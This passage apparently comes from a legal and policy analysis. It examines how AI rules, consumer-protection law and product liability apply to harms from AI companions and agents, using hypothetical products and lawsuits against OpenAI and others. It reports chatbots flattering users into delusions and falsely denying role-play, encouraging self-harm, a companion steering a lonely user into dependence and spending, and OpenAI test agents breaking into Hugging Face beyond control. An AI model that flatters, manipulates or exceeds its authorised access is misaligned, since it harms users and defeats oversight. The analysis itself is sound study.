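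The Act requires model providers to give these companies a "good understanding" of a model's capabilities and limitations. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that this duty is underspecified and that companies have few ways to demand more detail. A warning that the model "may make errors in long tasks" might satisfy the duty, but Product D's provider would need to know whether those errors start after fifty emails or five thousand.

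A company that takes someone else's model, adds a loop and connects it to a live database normally takes on the Act's separate role of system provider if it offers the resulting product under its own name. *Mind The Gap* overlooks this role when it argues that the Act has no clear place for such a company.

### Harm from a long sequence of permitted steps

Product D's user wants free evenings and lower spending. In the first week, the agent cancels the user's gym membership. In the second, it declines a dinner invitation. In the third, it starts filing messages from the user's sister as low priority because the user rarely answers them. In the fourth, it turns down two more invitations. By the fifth, the user no longer checks what the agent sends, and friends have stopped inviting the user.

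The user had permitted every step, and a reviewer of any one step would probably approve it. The harm is that the user withdraws from other people. Here, that harm builds up through the agent's actions, even though the user hardly talks to the agent.

*Regulating AI Agents* describes a real, much less serious case. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop for a month. Claude found suppliers and managed stock competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts when employees asked for them, and ended the month with a loss. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's offices it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Today's models are more capable, so the size of the losses matters less than their cause, which was mostly a series of small decisions.

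If Product D were high-risk, its provider would have to manage foreseeable risks under Article 9. *Regulating AI Agents* doubts that this duty would cover harm from emergent behaviour, because Article 9 is limited to risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design or information. *Mind The Gap* goes further and calls all of an agent's intermediate actions inherently unforeseeable.

That is too pessimistic for this example. Anyone who connects an agent like Product D to a calendar can predict that it will decline some invitations, though not which ones. The provider could send the user a weekly list of everyone the agent had turned down. Article 9 would therefore probably cover this harm if it applied, but it doesn't, because managing one person's mail isn't a high-risk use.

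The performance rules in Article 15 would add little even for a high-risk agent. They require accuracy, but each refusal accurately followed the user's instructions. They also require robustness, but the Act's provisions on robustness mainly concern technical faults and backup systems. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that these rules largely do not cover harms from extended real-world interactions.

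If the underlying model is in the systemic-risk class, its provider must test it in realistic conditions, including as part of an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* suggests this could mean giving an agent a long task, such as handling customer requests, and watching whether it starts to pursue its goal in problematic ways. The study finds that the Code of Practice's safeguards are better at stopping isolated harmful actions than at correcting an agent that goes wrong gradually.

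One person's lost friendships are not a systemic risk, but if agents caused millions of people to lose friends, the harm might fit the legal definition better than mass dependence on chatbots does. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and an agent needs a more capable model to work unsupervised for weeks than a chatbot needs to comfort someone.

That leaves whoever uses the agent. A business that deploys a high-risk agent has to monitor it and keep logs, although the business often controls the agent's permissions. A person using Product D at home isn't a deployer under the AI Act. So nobody has a clear duty under the Act to assess what happened to this user.

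### China's policy on agents

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued guidelines on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents them as part of a national campaign to spread AI use, so they are meant to promote agents as well as control them. HKU counts 19 priority areas, including health care, the courts and banking.

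Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* calls the framework highly significant because it treats agents as a separate subject of governance, no longer as just another application of language models. The Cyberspace Administration of China gives phone assistants and cloud-based agents as examples, which suggests that Product D is a typical case.

An official who required all five abilities in the definition could exclude some agents. For instance, a program that pays invoices but remembers nothing between tasks might lack "memory". Such an exclusion matters less in guidelines than it would in a statute with penalties. Including memory does help in assessing harm that builds up over time, because it draws attention to what an agent stores about its user.

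Officials seem most concerned about security. A commentary on the Chinese news site Huanqiu argues that agents need rules because they operate computers directly, so a failure can do more damage than a wrong answer. Its examples are faulty automatic transactions, malfunctioning equipment and leaks of private data. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao also cites research on stolen credentials and on hidden instructions that trick agents into unauthorised actions.

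All of these involve something going wrong at a particular moment. With Product D, nobody stole anything and the agent followed its instructions. The definition covers the agent, but a test for security failures would not detect the harm.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

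The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law deals with interference with rights that a community shares.

Neither law depends on what an agent is, so the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI's software meets a definition of one. The complaint describes the company's models as "complex software that can power autonomous AI 'agents'" only to explain the facts to the court. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that it misled the public about how safe its testing was.

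This was probably the easiest route for the state. The agents ran on experimental models inside OpenAI's research environment, so they had no customers, marketing or stated purpose that a product definition could apply to. Companion chatbot laws were irrelevant, and a law on consumer agents might not have covered them either.

OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

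General laws also have drawbacks. California could act only after the attack, and it has had trouble finding out what else happened. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state accuses the company of withholding details of the full set of incidents. An assessment duty would have required OpenAI to keep records before anyone sued.

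The penalties could also be small. California is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be at most $400,000. A court could count violations differently and reach a much higher figure, but the changes to OpenAI's testing that the state wants the court to order would probably matter more than the penalties.

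The case also provides little evidence about permitted steps. Product D only declined dinner invitations, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without authorisation.

### A companion that spends money

Imagine a companion called Robin whose provider advertises it as "a friend who takes care of things". It remembers what its user, Daniel, tells it. A timer activates it several times a day so that it can decide whether to message him. Daniel has also let it spend up to $50 at a time from his bank account.

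Robin detects that Daniel is lonely on Sundays and starts messaging him first. When he mentions being tired, it orders dinner so that they can "have a quiet night in". Soon it orders dinner three times a week, at $25 each time. After 17 weeks it has spent $1,275, with no order above half the limit, and Daniel has stopped going out with friends.

The product's companionship and purchasing functions reinforce each other. Daniel gave Robin access to his money because he trusts it as a friend, and the dinners it buys make it easier for him to stay at home and talk to it. Someone reviewing the conversations and payments separately could miss this, because Robin comes across as a kind companion and the payments are for ordinary takeaway meals.

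| Law or policy | The companion half | The agent half |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duty to disclose AI, and the ban on harmful manipulation | The same ban, if manipulation led to a harmful purchase |
| California's 2025 chatbot law | A companion chatbot, so it needs a crisis protocol | No specific duty about spending |
| New York's 2025 chatbot law | An AI companion if it asks unprompted emotional questions | No specific duty about spending |
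| China's companion Measures | Warnings about dependence, time reminders and a security assessment | Possibly part of the security assessment |
| China's agent guidelines | Covered only as "interaction" | Decisions and execution, with a focus on security |

The EU AI Act treats Robin as a single system, so it covers both companionship and buying dinner. But neither is a high-risk use, so the Act doesn't require the provider to manage their risks.

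Robin is easier to classify in New York because it sends messages first. A message such as "Are you feeling low today?" is plainly unprompted if Daniel hasn't opened the app since morning. The provider might still avoid New York's law, though probably not California's, by designing and marketing Robin mainly as a household organiser.

China comes closest to covering both halves, but it does so in separate documents. Under the companion Measures, giving Robin a bank card might count as a significant change that requires a new security assessment. An assessor could then ask how spending affects dependence, although the Measures do not clearly require this.

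A useful assessment would follow the whole product for months, measuring how often Robin starts a conversation, how many of its purchases keep Daniel at home and how many he reverses. It would also have to examine the software. Feng and colleagues found that companions and task assistants share the same mechanisms for memory and for contacting users, but that companions more often cite the relationship itself as a reason to make contact. Some companions also store a user's refusal as part of the relationship's history.

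Some of the systems studied enforce a refusal in code, while others rely only on a written instruction to the model. If code enforces Robin's $50 limit, the payment software will reject a $60 dinner even if the model tries to order it. If the limit is only an instruction, Robin might order the dinner anyway because Daniel has had a hard week.

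## Consumer-protection law, which needs no definition of AI

General consumer-protection law forbids unfair or deceptive trade practices, whatever the company sells. The US privacy group EPIC writes in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, "No law has an AI exemption." If Robin's dinners left Daniel worse off, a US attorney general could sue the provider without first deciding whether Robin was a companion or an agent.

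The law therefore covers an adult who confides in a general assistant as well as a child who uses a companion app. States now rely on it heavily. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and at least ten more have followed (Tulfo and Liu, 2026, *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*).

### The tests for unfairness and deception

The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. Every state has a similar law, which its attorney general enforces.

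Under the FTC's policy statement on unfairness, a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Congress later wrote these conditions into the statute. The statute, as quoted in *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024), covers a practice that "causes or is likely to cause" such an injury, so the FTC can act before anyone is hurt.

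Under the FTC's test for deception, a company must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, or a reasonable member of the group it was targeting. The misleading point must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's decisions about the product. The company need not have intended to deceive anyone.

State tests can be broader. Florida's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices covers a practice that conflicts with settled public policy and is also "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers", as quoted in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI. The "or" means a practice could be unfair without causing substantial injury. The state also bans unconscionable practices, in which a consumer has no meaningful choice and the terms are unreasonably one-sided.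 Florida argues that the law covers free chatbots too, because their users give their data in exchange.

### Four months with Product B

Suppose Product B's provider advertises its general assistant as "clear-headed help with anything" and turns memory on by default. A lonely adult signs up in January to plan meals. By February they use up the free allowance every night, so they start paying $20 a month. Whenever they complain about their sister, the assistant agrees and remembers the complaint. By the end of April they have paid $60, sleep badly and no longer answer their sister's calls.

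| Element | What a state would argue | What the provider would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair: substantial injury | The user lost sleep, a close relationship and $60 | The user got the service they paid for |
| Unfair: not reasonably avoidable | The user couldn't see that the assistant had learned to agree | The user could have closed the app on any evening |
| Unfair: not outweighed by benefits | Agreeing about the sister helped nobody | Memory and a warm tone help millions of people |
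| Deceptive: likely to mislead | "Clear-headed" concealed a tendency to flatter | The slogan is too vague to be a factual claim |
| Deceptive: reasonable consumer | Ordinary people take an assistant's agreement as independent | Everyone knows that chatbots make mistakes |
| Deceptive: material | The user wouldn't have paid for a flatterer | The user paid for longer conversations |

Under the FTC's statement, injury mainly means lost money or risks to health, and emotional effects alone don't ordinarily count. The lost sleep therefore supports the state's case more than the lost sister does. However, a small harm to many people can be substantial. If 200,000 users had each paid $60 in the same way, they would have paid $12 million in total.

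The provider's best defence is that the user could have stopped. The FTC normally trusts consumers to make their own choices unless the seller's conduct interferes with those choices. Research suggests that sycophancy does interfere, since even the ideally rational users modelled by Chandra and colleagues could spiral into a false belief. Being able to close an app does little to protect someone who can't tell that it is misleading them. The state would have a weaker case if the user had noticed their growing dependence and carried on anyway.

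The benefits to be weighed depend on how the state describes the practice. They are large if the practice is offering an assistant with memory, but close to zero if it is releasing a model that confirms users' suspicions about their families when a less agreeable version was available. The description therefore helps determine what is assessed, as a product definition does in other laws. But a state's lawyers write the description after they have seen the harm, so they can fit it to the case.

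Deception is easier to prove when the company has made a specific claim, such as that it tested the assistant for effects on mental health. If it has made none, the state has to argue that the company misled consumers by omission. That argument is strongest against a company that measured users' dependence on the assistant, found it and didn't disclose it. A company that never measured dependence has less to disclose, so deception law can give companies a reason not to assess their products.

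### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida's complaint has ten counts, four of them under the state's trade-practices law, and it names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Most of it concerns children, suicide and violence. But Florida also calls it unfair to offer a product with "features that promote compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use, including by children", which covers adults as well.

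Florida describes two such features, memory and sycophancy. OpenAI introduced memory in 2024 and turned it on by default, and Florida alleges that it draws users into ever more engagement. Florida also alleges that OpenAI designed the sycophancy to manipulate people into longer conversations. OpenAI has admitted that a version of its GPT-4o model "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but that isn't an admission that it wanted this result.

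The main adult example is Allan Brooks. According to Florida, he began chatting with ChatGPT about mathematics, and over several weeks it persuaded him that he had broken modern cryptography. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it said it wasn't. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

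Brooks's case shows how consumer law handles harm from extended interaction with a general assistant. Florida stresses that ChatGPT told Brooks to upgrade to a paid subscription, and that he did. The fee was probably his smallest loss, but it is the easiest to present as a consumer injury. Brooks lives in Canada and has sued OpenAI himself, so Florida would need evidence about people in its own state.

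Florida also calls it an unfair practice to offer a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing". If a court agreed, companies would have a legal reason to test their chatbots before release, even in a state with no chatbot law. The ruling might not specify which harms to test for, though, and Florida doesn't propose a testing method in its complaint.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). That ruling decided only which court would hear the case. Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the request.

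### The eight states, Kentucky and the FTC

In October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others. They also allege that these harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about how well it tests for safety. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents or friends what they have told it.

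Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have also passed chatbot laws, but those don't take effect until 2027. Even then, general consumer-protection law will cover more. Nebraska's chatbot law doesn't require operators to notice when an adult who never mentions suicide or self-harm is becoming paranoid. The state's attorney general can still sue over that paranoia under consumer-protection law if the state can show that an unfair or deceptive practice led to it.

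OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and keeps improving them. It also said that ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks during extended use, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A few teenagers could still be seriously overusing ChatGPT with an average that low. If one in a hundred spent four hours a day on it, they would add only 2.4 minutes to the average.

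The states' evidence may also be out of date. Fortune notes that all the incidents could predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states doubt that this version is any safer, and the advocacy group Common Sense Media has found that some of its protections don't work as intended.

Texas has sued OpenAI and Altman as well, over harmful advice and a chatbot it calls addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California's November suit over OpenAI's agents also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

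Earlier, in January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, under the state's consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Kentucky alleges that the company presented the app as safe for children while its chatbots exposed them to sexual content and encouraged self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* calls the complaint a template that other states can adapt to their own laws. A spokesperson told Tulfo and Liu that the company had removed open-ended chat for users under 18 in 2025.

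The FTC has so far asked companies for information instead of suing them. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character Technologies, to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers when they act as companions. The orders, which don't focus on adults, ask how the companies measure, test for and monitor harm before and after release. A company has to answer truthfully, but it can lawfully answer that it doesn't measure dependence.

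### What families allege

Private plaintiffs had filed at least 75 suits over alleged harm from chatbots by September 2026, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). Three of the best-known suits each followed a suicide.

| User and product | What the family alleges | The company's response | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer III, 14, Character.AI | A chatbot exploited and sexually groomed him during a long relationship | Argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech | Settled in January 2026 |
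| Adam Raine, 16, ChatGPT | ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and offered to help write a note | He misused ChatGPT, which told him to seek help more than 100 times | Pending in September 2026 |
| Jonathan Gavalas, 36, Gemini | Gemini formed a relationship with him and encouraged suicide and mass violence | Gemini referred him to a crisis hotline, and AI models "are not perfect" | Filed in March 2026, apparently undecided |

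Two of the three products are general assistants, and Gavalas was an adult, so a law limited to companion apps or to children would not have covered his case.

OpenAI and Google both cite crisis referrals, which are also what state chatbot laws mainly require. A referral is a good answer to the claim that a chatbot ignored a suicidal message, but a weaker one to the claim that months of conversation helped make the person suicidal, because a chatbot can give out a hotline number and then return to the same conversation.

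Each of these cases involves a death, so none tests whether a company is liable to someone who has only become dependent or withdrawn. Product B's user would struggle to bring such a case because US courts are generally reluctant to award damages for emotional harm without physical injury.

### Whether a chatbot is a "product"

Private lawsuits don't depend on a definition of AI either, but they often depend on the definition of "product". Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product can be liable for injuries the product causes even if the company was careful. If a chatbot counts as a service instead, the injured person usually has to prove that the company was negligent.

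The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit brought by Sewell Setzer's mother. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. She treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The case settled before any trial or appeal, so other courts are free to disagree.

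The line between the app and its expressions is hard to draw for extended-interaction harm. Turning memory on by default is clearly part of Product B's design, and the sentence "Your sister has always been jealous of you" is clearly an expression. Sycophancy falls between the two because it comes from training but appears only in what the model writes. A plaintiff could reasonably call it a design defect if the logs showed the same agreement on every subject, as Adler's percentages suggest for Brooks.

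OpenAI disputes this approach in three suits alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It has asked a federal court to dismiss them, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and that the company isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It has also argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow responds that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

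No appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot is a product under strict liability law. Florida's own suit, filed in state court, also claims that ChatGPT is one, so state and federal judges in Florida could reach different answers.

Florida says the design is defective on three grounds: ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, its risks outweigh its benefits, and OpenAI could have used a reasonable alternative design. The third ground is promising for cases about delusion. Knox and colleagues define harm through a similar comparison with a more responsible design. Aquilina and colleagues found a wide gap between models, which is fairly good evidence that a safer design was possible.

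### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply from 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product. Under the directive, companies are liable for death and personal injury, which includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health".

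Product B's user could claim if they developed a psychosis or depression that a doctor diagnosed, but probably not if they only became lonelier and lost touch with their sister. Dependence on a chatbot has no diagnosis of its own, so a claim for it might fail unless a doctor could describe it as another condition.

Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence if an injured person's claim is plausible, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, which is relevant to an assistant that changes with its user.

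Courts must also presume a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The AI Act's definitions matter again here because they help determine which rules apply to a product. A high-risk system that lacked the required risk management process might trigger the presumption, but the lack of that process wouldn't trigger it for a companion app that isn't required to have one.

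A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A company that never looked for the defect can't use this defence if the defect was discoverable. The large amount of published research on sycophancy and dependence is weakening the defence, so companies have a stronger reason to assess their products than they do under American deception law.

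The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so European courts may have the same difficulty as the judge in *Garcia* in separating the app from its words. It also covers only products that companies put on the market after 9 December. If a user started with Product B in October and fell ill in February, the provider could argue that the older rules apply, which less clearly cover software. Which rules apply could depend on whether an update in between changed the assistant enough to make it a new product.

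### Europe's rules on unfair practices

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is the closest European equivalent of the American tests. It bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. It also bans misleading claims and omissions, and aggressive practices such as undue influence.

In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the European Commission says "economic behaviour" includes deciding to keep using a service, for example by scrolling through a feed. A companion that pleads with users not to leave could therefore break the rules even if it never sells them anything.

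Under the guidance, vulnerability can also depend on a person's circumstances, not only on age or infirmity. That might help a lonely adult, whose loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under the AI Act's ban on exploitation. But the directive protects consumers' economic interests, not their health, so an authority would have to describe four months of growing isolation as a distorted choice to keep using the app.

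The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter. The Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on a text, and companies would need time to comply, so the act can't bind anyone soon. Whether it will help Product B's user depends on how it defines addictive design. A definition based on features such as infinite scrolling wouldn't cover an assistant that people return to because it agrees with them.

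### The price of covering everything

Consumer-protection law can cover every product because it doesn't specify in advance what companies should look for. It covers all four test products, including Product C, the shop's chatbot that ends up discussing a divorce, and Product D, the agent that turns down invitations. But it doesn't require providers to assess any of them beforehand.

The FTC can stop a practice that is merely likely to cause injury, but in practice regulators usually act late because they tend to learn about a danger from people who have already been hurt. Raine died in April 2025, and Florida sued 14 months later, citing his death. By then OpenAI had moved from GPT-4o to newer models.

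Causation is also hard to prove, especially for individuals. Product B's user was already lonely when they signed up. Zhao and colleagues found that blocking AI assistants slightly reduced loneliness on average, but an average effect doesn't show whether the product made this user lonelier. A state has an easier task because it can argue that a practice was likely to harm consumers as a group without proving how each one was injured.

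The chat logs help both because they give a complete written record of how the injury developed, and few injuries leave one. Lawyers can use the logs to show how a chatbot's answers changed over four months, but not to show the phone calls that the user didn't make.

Under this general law, a court order or settlement can require a particular company to undergo assessments. In 2012 Facebook agreed with the FTC to have its privacy practices independently assessed every two years for 20 years. Levy reports that in August 2026 the company, now called Meta, agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. A similar settlement could require Product B's provider to measure how dependent its users become and to let an outsider check the results.

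Such a duty would bind only the company that settled. Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, and OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Levy that the company wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The argument is self-interested but fair, because people who became dependent on a competitor's assistant would get nothing from OpenAI's settlement.
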